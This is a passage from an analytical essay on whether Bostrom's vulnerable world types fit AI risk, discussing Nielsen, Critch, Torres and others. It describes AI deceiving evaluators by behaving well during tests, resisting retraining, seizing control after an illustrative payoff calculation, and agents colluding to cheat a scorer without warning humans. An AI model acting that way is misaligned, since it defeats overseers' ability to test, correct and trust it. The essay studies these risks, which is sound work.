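Nielsen is less concerned with whether an AI system goes rogue than with the power it gives whoever uses it. His first example is a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligent system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. He bases the example on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s. By one historian's account, police found enough sarin in the cult's possession to kill more than four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens because the cult was not very good at carrying them out. Nielsen worries that AI "may greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

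Developers can train systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen does not expect this safeguard to hold. Armies and open-source groups will want systems with fewer restrictions, and people can remove the restrictions from a published model. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining one to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen concludes that the existence of superintelligence is the problem, even if every system starts out well behaved.

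This points to a Type-1 vulnerability. AI discovers or explains an easy method of mass destruction, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", and the apocalyptic residual uses it. His argument is persuasive as a warning about Case C. He describes Bostrom's hypothesis as the existence of some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of people. That is roughly a Type-1 vulnerability with a much higher death toll than Bostrom requires. Bostrom also counts "safe first strike" as a vulnerability, even though launching a nuclear first strike takes a superpower's arsenal.

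Nielsen's account of why people build superintelligence sounds more like Type-2. In his 2023 notes, he writes that everyone has an individual incentive to take part "even if that poses an enormous collective risk" (correcting an obvious slip in his wording). In the 2025 essay, he adds that many people want power over others, and that rival states and companies would build systems with conflicting aims. Wanting to dominate a rival is an ordinary motive and does not put anyone in the apocalyptic residual.

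One objection to Nielsen is that an AI system could go rogue without discovering a recipe for ruin or any other special technology. Robots much like today's could gradually take over farms, power stations and transport. If the systems controlling them colluded, they could one day cut people off from food and electricity. Nielsen could answer that the AI itself is the dangerous technology. The counterargument is that this stretches the vulnerable world hypothesis, which usually concerns something that people can use to destroy the world with few resources.

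The objection is too strong when applied to the whole hypothesis, because Bostrom's definition of technology is broad enough to include AI systems and only Type-1 requires destruction to be easy. It works much better against Type-1. People in the robot scenario use the AI to run farms and power stations, and, as in Case A, nobody uses it to destroy anything. Type-1 requires someone with destructive aims to be using the technology, and no human in the scenario has such aims.

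The same difficulty affects Nielsen's claim that it doesn't matter who holds the power. He includes "out-of-control machines" among those who might wield it. A machine that uses a recipe for ruin is a user of that technology as well as a technology itself. Nielsen insists that he is not dismissing rogue AI or worrying only about misuse. His view is consistent, but it doesn't support the interpretation that only humans act.

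### Processes that do not depend on particular agents

Another possibility is that asking which human or machine caused the disaster is a mistake. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

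His main story, "The Production Web", begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs, and companies that hold out fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities, and eventually replace nearly all their workers. Goods become extremely cheap, so nobody can easily show in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators lose track of the transactions. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

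Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, while governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract more of the new companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce keeps driving events in the same direction. Critch declines to call that pressure an agent because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth.

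Of Bostrom's types, Type-2b fits these stories best. Critch offers two explanations of the outcome. One is that competitive pressure gradually excluded humans from control. The other is that many agents together destroyed humanity, with none "primarily causally responsible", which is close to Bostrom's definition of Type-2b. The incentives are ordinary, such as profit and convenience, and one company's refusal to automate would make as little difference as one driver's decision to walk. The countries that relax their rules resemble the states in "worse global warming" that leave the cost of cutting emissions to others. The remedies are also similar. Critch wants less intense competition and more cooperative dealings between companies, though he also thinks it would help to give every agent a strong aversion to harming humanity.

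Case D, with its many small shortcuts, fits the technology reading even better. On this reading, the companies are the many weak actors, and their agents are like badly maintained cars. Inspections and fines would be sensible remedies because nothing in Case D tries to defeat the enforcement system as a whole.

The Production Web fits less well toward its end. In "worse global warming", people burn the fuel throughout, and a government can fine them afterwards. In Critch's story, people make the early choices, but the last and most destructive steps have no human participants. When some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. One can still classify the disaster by the managers' decisions at the beginning, though the managers left long before the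 water ran out.

Critch also challenges Bostrom's distinction between bad luck and coordination failure. In "Flash War", two countries build automated systems to detect an attack and respond with all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, human officers receive the false alarm and give the order themselves, with the same result. Critch accepts that we could call either war an accident and try to make the detectors more reliable. But he argues that the policy of answering threats with greater threats was also an essential cause, and that the two descriptions are compatible. Nielsen points to a real precedent, the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, which was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were killed.

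Bostrom would presumably classify both wars as Type-2a, since better coordinated governments would never have built such a system. His rule gives a definite answer, but someone who follows it might neglect the detectors. Critch's approach is more useful for prevention because it covers both causes, but less useful for classification because the same event can have several labels.

He also quotes a passage from the research group AI Impacts in which the blame doesn't fall on one side alone. An entrepreneur called Bob uses a misaligned system because it gives him a great business, while the system gets the future. AI Impacts writes, "They chose it together". This describes the administrators in Case A well, since they gave the system more access because it made their work easier. But it also treats the system as having made a choice, which someone who thinks that only humans act would have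 to reject.

### Hazards that respond to countermeasures

If the AI is classified as a technology, each case fits at least one type. Cases A and B are Type-0 or Type-2a, depending on what the company believed and whether it was racing. Case C is Type-1, and Case D is Type-2b. However, this classification omits the AI's ability to anticipate countermeasures in Cases A and B. A strangelet cannot do this, and it would convert matter in the same way whether or not physicists were looking for it and whatever a safety review found.

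This matters most for testing. If three independent tests each catch 90 per cent of faulty products, a product with an ordinary fault has a one in a thousand chance of passing all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the system in Case A recognizes a test and behaves well until it is over, so it may pass all three. A fourth or fifth test of the same kind would increase the company's confidence without making the fault more likely to be caught. The company could then sincerely believe that the risk was 0.5 per cent, launch the system, and appear to have had a Type-0 accident. Bad luck would be a poor explanation for the wrong estimate, however, because the system's behavior misled the company.

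Someone who classifies the AI as a technology could reply that many things without aims resist countermeasures. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, and we don't call them actors. The comparison is fair for some versions of Case B. If defenders delete the copies they can find, the remaining copies will tend to be hard to find, even if no copy planned anything. But bacteria become resistant only after a drug has killed the susceptible ones. Variation and selection alone would not explain the behavior of the system in Case A, which changes before anyone has used the countermeasure against it, because the system can predict what the company would do with a bad result.

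Bostrom's definitions allow the defender to still call this an unusual fault that conceals itself, but that description is a poor guide to precautions. The natural response to a possible hidden fault is to test more thoroughly before launch, and those tests reveal less the more capable such a system is. People who knew that the system anticipates their moves would take other precautions, such as limiting its access whatever the tests showed.

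The closest thing to such a hazard in Bostrom's paper is the "runaway mob", which kills everyone it meets who refuses to join and so keeps getting larger and harder to stop. He cites a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak for comparison. He classifies the mob as a Type-2b vulnerability because a great many people each have a strong incentive to join, and he suggests that an invention could make such scenarios more likely. His example is a clever financial mechanism, built on cryptography, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger or do more damage.

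Like the mob, the copies in Case B grow by their own activity, and each gain makes the next one easier. In both cases, punishing the offenders afterwards would be too late, although it would work against polluters. Bostrom thinks stopping a vulnerability of this kind might require states to have unprecedented powers of surveillance and social control, although he says most Type-2b vulnerabilities need no such powers. The example shows that his scheme can accommodate a danger that spreads and fights back, even when nobody designed it to.

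But the mob is made of people, who join because they are afraid of dying and would have a reason to leave if a government could protect them. The mob can anticipate its opponents because its members notice the police coming, warn one another and change their route. The copies in Case B need no recruits. They can rent computers from people who don't know who the customer is, and a promise of protection would not persuade any copy to stop. If the copies avoid a search before it begins, their anticipation can't be attributed to any person in the case.

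## Classifying the AI as an actor

The other option is to count the AI system as one of the actors. Bostrom describes three kinds of actor who could do the damage for reasons of their own: the apocalyptic residual (Type-1), a few powerful actors (Type-2a) and many weak ones (Type-2b). He never puts an AI system in any of these roles, and hardly anyone else has tried, so arguments for or against each role must rest mostly on his definitions.

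### The apocalyptic residual, clause by clause

By Bostrom's definition, members of the residual would act "in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". The first half of this definition concerns conduct rather than motive, so an extortionist who blows up a city for money still belongs to the residual. The system in Case A also meets this half of the definition, although it seeks electricity and factories and is not hostile to the people who need them.

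The half about accepting harm to oneself fits less well. Members of the residual would go ahead even if it meant dying, so threats don't deter them. Bostrom concludes that deterrence is inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. The system in Case A, by contrast, expects to gain. It waited for years because an early attempt would have failed, and it would presumably have kept waiting if the administrators had kept a reliable way to switch it off. In this respect it is less like a nihilist than like a conqueror, who can be deterred by a strong enough defense.

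How much an AI system would harm itself by destroying civilization depends on how much it still needs people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing lineages of AI systems whose members share the same weights and infrastructure. Failures occasionally strike a whole lineage, and people can help restore it. If AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they never drive human numbers to zero. That protection can disappear once AI can recover and grow without human help. A Case A system that still relied on human engineers would therefore seriously harm itself by cutting off their electricity, and it would meet the clause about cost only if it went ahead despite that harm.

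The answer may be different for a single copy. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. These agents wanted passing scores and caused nothing close to devastation, but their behavior suggests that a copy may sacrifice a great deal when the other copies benefit, as a suicide bomber does for a movement.

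The agent in Case C comes closest to the residual. Its user gave it a destructive aim, and it values its own survival only as a means to that aim. Bostrom treats the residual as a product of the diversity of human character and circumstance, which changes slowly if at all, but in Case C one member of the residual can enlarge it in an afternoon by paying for more computing power.

Type-1 also requires a technology that is easy to use. Bostrom attributes the danger to the "very widespread proliferation of destructive capability". Case A instead depends on one system having abilities and access that no other actor has, and that take it years to acquire. Bostrom relaxes the requirement when a single act can kill billions, as in "moderately easy bio-doom", but even there the danger comes from the large number of small groups that could attempt it.

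| Part of the definition | Human member of the residual | System in Case A | Copies in Case B | Agent in Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in ways that destroy civilization | Yes | Yes | As a side effect | Yes |
| Would do so at high cost to itself | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps single copies | Yes |
| Has means that are easy and widespread | Yes | No | Partly, since anyone can rent computers | Only if such means exist |
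| Is one of many separate actors who could do it | Yes | No | Many copies, but of one system | As many as the user can pay for |

### Independent people and identical copies

Bostrom expects attackers to come from the residual because of the law of large numbers. A randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

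The calculation assumes that people differ from one another. If *N* actors are independent and each has a probability *q* of being destructive, then:

chance of at least one destructive actor = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

For a million actors at one in a million each, this comes to about 63 per cent.

If a million identical copies of an AI system share one disposition, the only uncertainty is which disposition training produced. There is a one-in-a-million chance that it is destructive, in which case all million copies are. The expected number of destructive actors is 1, the same as for a million actors who each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of being destructive.

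| A million actors | Chance that at least one is destructive | How many, if any are | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, *q* = one in a million | 63 per cent | Usually one or two | 1 |
| Identical, *q* = one in a million | 0.0001 per cent | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Independent, *q* = 10 per cent | Practically 100 per cent | About 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Identical, *q* = 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

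Which population is safer depends on how many attackers it takes to cause devastation. If one is enough, a million independent actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being destructive, are over 600,000 times as dangerous as the identical copies. If it takes ten at once, the copies are more dangerous, because the chance of ten or more destructive actors is still one in a million for the copies but only about one in nine million for the independent actors. A takeover like the one in Case A, which needs the copies in banks, utilities and ministries to act together, would practically never happen among independent actors with such a low *q*.

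A developer could be unsure enough about a new model's hidden aims to put the chance that it belongs to the apocalyptic residual at 10 per cent, far higher than anyone's estimate of the share of humanity that does. If a million actors were independent, a 10 per cent rate would produce about 100,000 destructive ones, and people would notice the first few hundred long before the rest had done their worst damage. If the million were identical copies of one model, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none was destructive and a 10 per cent chance that all were. Destructive copies that were all disposed to wait might cause no scattered early incidents to serve as a warning.

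The difference also affects which remedies are worth trying. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be, and for many possible technologies half the residual would still be enough to cause devastation. For identical copies, halving *q* halves the risk. Bostrom considers changing people's motives nearly hopeless, but changing an AI's motives could therefore be one of the better options, provided that developers can tell whether their training has worked.

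Copies can share a disposition and still act differently. In the main version of Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage passes on a probability of helping people, and each copy acts independently with that probability. (An appendix considers copies that coordinate.) If training reliably produced a model with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something catastrophic on each run, a million independent runs would again carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. So identical copies can belong in either row of the table, depending on whether the uncertainty is about what training produced or about what happens in a particular run.

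### How alike real AI systems are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these two sources of error. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which recurs from run to run as it would if every copy had the same fault, and variance, which changes between runs. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every run. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

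This is evidence against the identical extreme, and especially against Case A, since a takeover that lasts for years is a very long task. It is less reassuring about harms that need only one attacker, because a million runs of an erratic system give something like a million independent chances of an attack. The models studied are also well behind current ones, although larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones on the hardest questions.

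On short factual questions, copies of the same model are much more alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often language models made the same mistakes. Between copies of one model the errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. They convert a correlation *ρ* into an effective number of independent forecasters:

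effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5. Making the models' answers more random lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 without much loss of accuracy. Training the models on human preferences, which developers do partly to make them safer, raised the correlation. The study used small open models and questions with two possible answers.

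Models from different companies are also less independent than they might seem. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between four model families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The similarity may be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

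If hidden aims behaved like these errors, the number of separately trained models would matter more than the number of copies. Ten independent models, each with a 10 per cent chance of a destructive disposition, would give a 65 per cent chance that at least one had it. If the ten models either all had the disposition or all lacked it, the chance would be 10 per cent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI safe to see how far they fail under the same conditions. Where they do fail under the same conditions, companies that use different techniques could still end up with the same flaw.

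A correlation alone does not determine the chance of disaster. In the earlier example of a million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being destructive, a correlation of 0.68 between any two copies could arise in different ways. If all the copies behave identically with a probability of 68 per cent and independently otherwise, the chance of at least one destructive copy is about 20 per cent. The same correlation could arise if each training run gives its copies a rate of destructive behavior that is nearly always close to zero and very occasionally high. Under the beta-binomial, the standard model of this kind, the chance is below one in 100,000. The published correlations are consistent with both models, and they concern mistakes about facts, which may be a poor guide to aims.

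Evidence about harmful conduct is scarcer. In the sabotage experiment described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, so the same model behaved differently in the same situation. The Hugging Face attack provides evidence on a larger scale, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to one internal research model, so most of the attackers were probably copies of it. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. Identical copies may therefore behave quite differently until they face the same circumstances.

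Once they were together, the agents behaved more uniformly. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, counts at least twenty agents that asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating, and reports that METR found no evidence of any agent trying to warn a human. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of warning a human, the chance of none doing so would have been about 6 in a million. Many agents may have had no obvious way to contact anyone. METR also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and it says these tools were often unreliable. Still, it is hard to imagine 1,200 human employees joining or watching a crime for days without any of them reporting it.

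Real systems therefore lie between the extremes, and their position seems to depend on the task. Copies behave most alike in short, similar situations and diverge during long ones unless they can communicate.

### A powerful actor with an incentive

Type-2a seems to fit the system in Case A better. By the time it locks out the administrators, the system has the power to devastate civilization. It also has an incentive much like the one in "safe first strike", because the company would retrain the system on discovering its aim, and whichever of the two acts first will prevail.

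Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose that control is worth 1 to the system, continued service is worth 0.5, and retraining, which would erase its aim, is worth 0. If the system waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that the company discovers its aim and retrains it, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If a failed takeover also leads to retraining, the system does better to attempt one whenever its chance of success is above 35 per cent. If the company gets better at detecting hidden aims but no better at stopping a takeover, so that the chance of discovery rises to 60 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.2 and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Similarly, two nuclear powers have more reason to strike first when their missile submarines become easier to track. A believable promise never to retrain the system would raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

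A member of the residual would not respond to such changes, so this is evidence for the Type-2a reading. The difficulty is that Bostrom requires incentives that would lead "a wide range of normally motivated actors in their situation" to do the damage. We can test this by putting someone else in the same position. Almost any other politician in the American president's place in "safe first strike" would still fear being struck first. But if a human administrator with the same access replaced the system in Case A, nearly all of the incentive would disappear, because the administrator has no secret aim that retraining would erase and would also have to live without electricity.

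One reply is that the replacement should be another AI system. If gaining power and avoiding retraining would be useful for very different aims, then a wide range of AI systems in that position would be tempted. This reply fits Bostrom's reason for the condition, which is that when there are few actors, the danger is serious only if a typical one would act. If a typical AI system with that much access would take control, the danger is just as serious, whatever a human administrator would do.

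Tarsney and Thorstad disagree about how typical such behavior would be. If Thorstad is right that only a rare aim leads to a takeover, the system in Case A is an unusual actor, and the reply fails. Type-2a would then fit only in the weaker sense that the system is powerful and responds to incentives.

### Recognizably human motives

Bostrom's third condition for the semi-anarchic default is that the distribution of motives is wide and recognizably human. This condition describes a whole population, so it still holds if the system in Case A is one strange actor among eight billion people.

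It is less clear that the condition holds in Cases B and D, where AI agents could outnumber people. If most of the world's actors had motives that no human shares, the distribution of motives would no longer be recognizably human. On a literal reading, the world would then have left the semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis predicts devastation only for a civilization that stays in that default condition, so it would not cover a catastrophe that these agents caused. Bostrom clearly didn't intend this. He lists getting rid of the human range of motives among the possible ways to make the world safer, and he imagines doing it by making people more peaceful, not by adding actors with worse motives.

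The motives of AI systems may not be so alien, though. The copies in Case B are motivated by money and continued existence, as humans often are. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat in a test that some of them couldn't pass, and when one discovered the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Language models learn from human writing, so we should expect some resemblance, but it may be superficial. A person who cheats in an exam usually also cares about friends, sleep and staying out of prison, which limits what they will do to pass. Nielsen suggests only that the category might be unclear for beings very unlike us, and current AI systems seem to be a good example.

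AI agents are harder to reconcile with the "wide" part of Bostrom's "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives" than with the "human" part. A million people have a million sets of motives, most of which get in the way of any one plan, while a million copies of one model have something much closer to a single set. Even if that set were entirely human, a world where such copies made many of the decisions would lack the variety that Bostrom assumes.

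### Many AI agents

Case D fits Type-2b about as well when the agents are the actors as when the companies are. Lo and Zhao describe a more abstract version of the problem, in which AI systems that use all their resources to reproduce do some harm to people, and the harm matters more as AI becomes more abundant. No system in the model has the goal of hurting anyone. Natural selection can even preserve some helpful behavior, but too little for the human population to survive.

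The fit is imperfect because Bostrom has in mind "a mass of independent actors" who each respond to an incentive such as saving money. An agent in Case D takes the shortcut because training rewarded shortcuts in the past, and it may gain nothing from this one. If the agents are copies, they are not very independent either. That could make the problem easier to solve than "worse global warming", since retraining one model would change the behavior of all its copies, which can't be done with drivers. But copies are also more likely to fail at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the AI need not stay active while the damage spreads, because in a sufficiently fragile system one consequential action could start a series of failures that continues by itself.

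### An invention that adds an actor

The difficulties with Types 1 and 2a have a common source. In each of Bostrom's main examples, a technology gives new powers or incentives to actors who already exist, and the abstract of his paper refers to changes in "people's capabilities or incentives". The nihilist would still be a nihilist without the easy bomb, and the superpowers would still be rivals without trackable submarines. In Case A, the invention supplies the motive as well as the means, because nobody would have the AI system's goal if the system did not exist.

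Bostrom makes the same assumption when he discusses remedies. He considers changing what people want "within a more or less constant population of actors". He leaves for later how coordination could reduce the effective number of independent actors, and he does not consider an invention that increases it.

A good objection to this is that Bostrom counts institutional designs as technologies, and some of them have created new actors, such as the joint-stock company and the modern state. By the early nineteenth century, the East India Company had its own army and ruled large parts of India. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on the state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Companies and states both fit under Type-2a in his scheme.

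But people run companies and states, and the motives of those people limit what the organizations do. The directors of the East India Company wanted profits, and Parliament could question, fine or replace them. Even if List is right that such organizations are agents in their own right, they still have human members. An AI system has no members who might refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. Bostrom's types can accommodate a new actor, but not one without human members.

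### Peoples and hominids overcome by outsiders

The nearest precedent in Bostrom's paper is the extinction of the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, two other kinds of human. He thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to cause it. He also mentions the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He sets all these cases aside because the inventions came from elsewhere, so none counts as a black ball in the strict sense.

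In other ways they look a lot like Case A. A new actor arrives with aims of its own and abilities that the existing population can't match. The disaster can happen without anyone in the existing population being reckless, apocalyptic or caught in a race. The Neanderthals are the closest parallel, since the newcomers were a different kind of human. None of the four types of vulnerability sensibly describes what destroyed the Neanderthals.

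Bostrom separates a civilization's own inventions from outside threats, but AI could be both. The civilization at risk invents it, as the definition of a black ball requires, but the AI may then behave like an outsider. Ćirković's example of Ye Wenjie falls between the two categories. An alien fleet invades, but he classifies the danger by the woman who invited it. Treating the developer as the actor in Case A follows the same logic and has the same drawback, since it leaves the AI out of the classification just as Ćirković leaves out the fleet.

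The precedents also differ from Case A in ways that weaken them as predictions. Many of the deaths in the Americas came from diseases that the Europeans did not understand, so they were not the result of anyone's aims. The newcomers were human, which made trade, treaties and marriage possible. The existing populations also had no say in what the newcomers were like, whereas developers have a good deal of influence, though imperfect control, over an AI system's character.

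History offers examples for both optimists and pessimists about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects cases from many fields, starting with imbalances of power that ended in takeover, to show that fears about superintelligence follow a familiar pattern. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, by contrast, argues that actors with conflicting goals have often reached non-catastrophic arrangements, between species and between human groups, and that there is no reason to expect different odds for people and AI.

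A catalog of disasters can't show how common disasters are, so the optimists have a point about frequency. Their last step is harder to accept, because many of the peaceful arrangements were between parties that needed each other or could do each other serious harm. In Lo and Zhao's model, people are safer while AI depends on them for its recovery, and the system in Case A spends several years getting rid of that dependence.

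## How other risk classifications place AI that acts on its own

Other risk classifications differ on whether an AI system is something people use or one of the parties that might do the damage. This section compares them using Case A, in which a company's agent hides an unintended aim for years while it gains access to banks, utilities and ministries, and then locks the administrators out. Except where a paper discusses a similar scenario, the placements of Case A are inferences from the published definitions.

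### Tools and agents

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that writers on existential risk had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly examined who might use them. Torres defines a tool as a technology that can serve somebody's purposes, and an agent as anything, whatever it is made of, that has "the capacity to choose its own actions in the world". A technological catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, requires both. The agent causes it through "error or terror", meaning by accident or on purpose.

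To show why agents matter, Torres imagines two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. World Y is more likely to destroy itself, though someone who counted only the technologies would think World X more dangerous.

This comparison assumes that inventing a tool leaves the set of agents unchanged. If the peaceful inhabitants of World X built the system in Case A, they would add an agent as well as a tool, and their own peacefulness would no longer protect them. Torres classes narrow AI as a tool, but writes that a system with human-level intelligence or more "becomes an agent in its own right". Superintelligence therefore heads Torres's list of five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose. The others are individuals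 or groups with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres notes that most authors had treated superintelligence as a technological risk instead.

The pairing of tool and agent still applies if one system can be a tool at first and an agent later. During the years when the system in Case A behaves well, it is a tool and the administrators are the agents, whose error is to give it more access. During the lockout the system is the agent, and its tools are the payment systems, power stations and factories. Torres similarly thinks that a superintelligence would be dangerous only when combined with something like nuclear weapons or biotechnology. Programmers who deliberately made a system hostile would also count as dangerous agents, even though they would not cause the disaster directly.

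The "error or terror" distinction is harder to apply to the system itself. Torres argues that anyone who set out to cause human extinction would have to be suicidal and want everyone else dead. The system in Case A is neither suicidal nor hostile. Torres expects a superintelligence to destroy humanity because people are in its way, rather than out of malice. Torres still lists it among the agents who would act on purpose.

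The lockout in Case A isn't an error either. The system foresees the deaths and goes ahead because they don't matter to it. Torres uses superintelligent error to mean a disastrous mistake, which even a friendly system could make, and argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee against mistakes. Humans are the cleverest animals, yet they caused climate change. The system's conduct in Case A therefore falls somewhere between error and terror.

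*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) later reassessed the framework, sorting actors by their aims instead of their identities and motives. The four aims are to kill a large part of the human population, to destroy civilization, to trigger global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. This classification suits Case C, where the user gives the agent an aim and the user's motive does not affect what the agent does. It does not suit Case A, because the system has none of the four aims and ruins civilization only as a by-product.

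The 2023 chapter also discusses Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. Torres recommends combining it with the older approach. In Case A, the most responsible party under Kemp's concept is the company. Adding the concept would therefore correct a framework that looked only at the system, but it would not supply the missing aim.

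### Different answers at different stages

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies each extinction risk by how it starts, how it grows into a global catastrophe, and how it reaches everyone.

The first classification depends on how many people cause the disaster and what they knew or intended. When a small group causes the disaster, the risk is "unseen" if they were unaware of the possible harm, an "accident" if they foresaw the harm as a possibility but did not intend it, and "malicious" if they intended it. The second depends on whether the risk is large from the outset, grows through "leverage" in a few big steps, or cascades through many smaller ones. The third includes "agency risk", in which deliberate actors try to reach everybody and can anticipate the survivors' plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say these actors could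 be human or nonhuman, and mention machines and aliens.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give five worked examples, one of which is close to Case A. In it, an AI agent becomes powerful through unforeseen rapid learning and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They classify this disaster as unseen in origin, leveraged in its growth and an agency risk at the end. The AI is therefore a surprising product when the disaster begins and an actor when it ends. The earlier attempt to classify Case A by both its launch and its final act produced labels that seemed to conflict, but here the labels are compatible because each describes a different stage.

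Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified the origin of Case A as unseen because they knew of no machine learning algorithm that could behave this way. Since then, models have secretly worked against their operators in experiments, and developers have published estimates of the risk from misalignment. The same disaster would now count as an accident because its makers would have foreseen the possibility.

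The other adjustment is more awkward because agency risk applies only to the final stage, in which a global catastrophe becomes extinction. Case A passes Bostrom's threshold earlier, once world output has fallen by half for long enough. If the disaster stops short of extinction, the scheme has no class for an AI actor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a cascading risk can spread further if it is hard to recognize, but their example is a disease with a long incubation period, which involves no deliberate concealment.

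The three stages also help with deciding where to intervene. The probability of extinction from a given risk is:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. The overall chance of extinction, *p*, is the product of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5, and *e* is 0.9 because an AI is looking for survivors. Then *p* is 0.09. Reducing *c* by 0.1 halves *p* to 0.045, but reducing *e* by the same amount only lowers *p* to 0.08. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually recommend spending on all three stages, and they suggest that staffed underground refuges might help even against agency risk. They add that a probability close to 1 may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. An opponent that anticipates survival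 plans would keep *e* high, which is a reason to concentrate on the earlier stages.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people working on AI policy commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accidents as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". Case A is an accident under this definition, as is a self-driving car misreading the road.

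Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both classes draw attention to the last step before the harm. They propose adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the avalanche.

Their best evidence is the 2018 Uber crash, for which Turchin and Denkenberger recommended better recognition of pedestrians. That would not have helped, since later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the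 self-driving unit.

The structural perspective would explain just as well why the company in Case A launched its agent. It explains less of what happened next, because the system would resist repair and a switched-off brake does not. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast structure with "agency", the agents they mean are people. They associate the older class of misuse with changing a malicious person's motives or access, and the older class of accidents with making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious.

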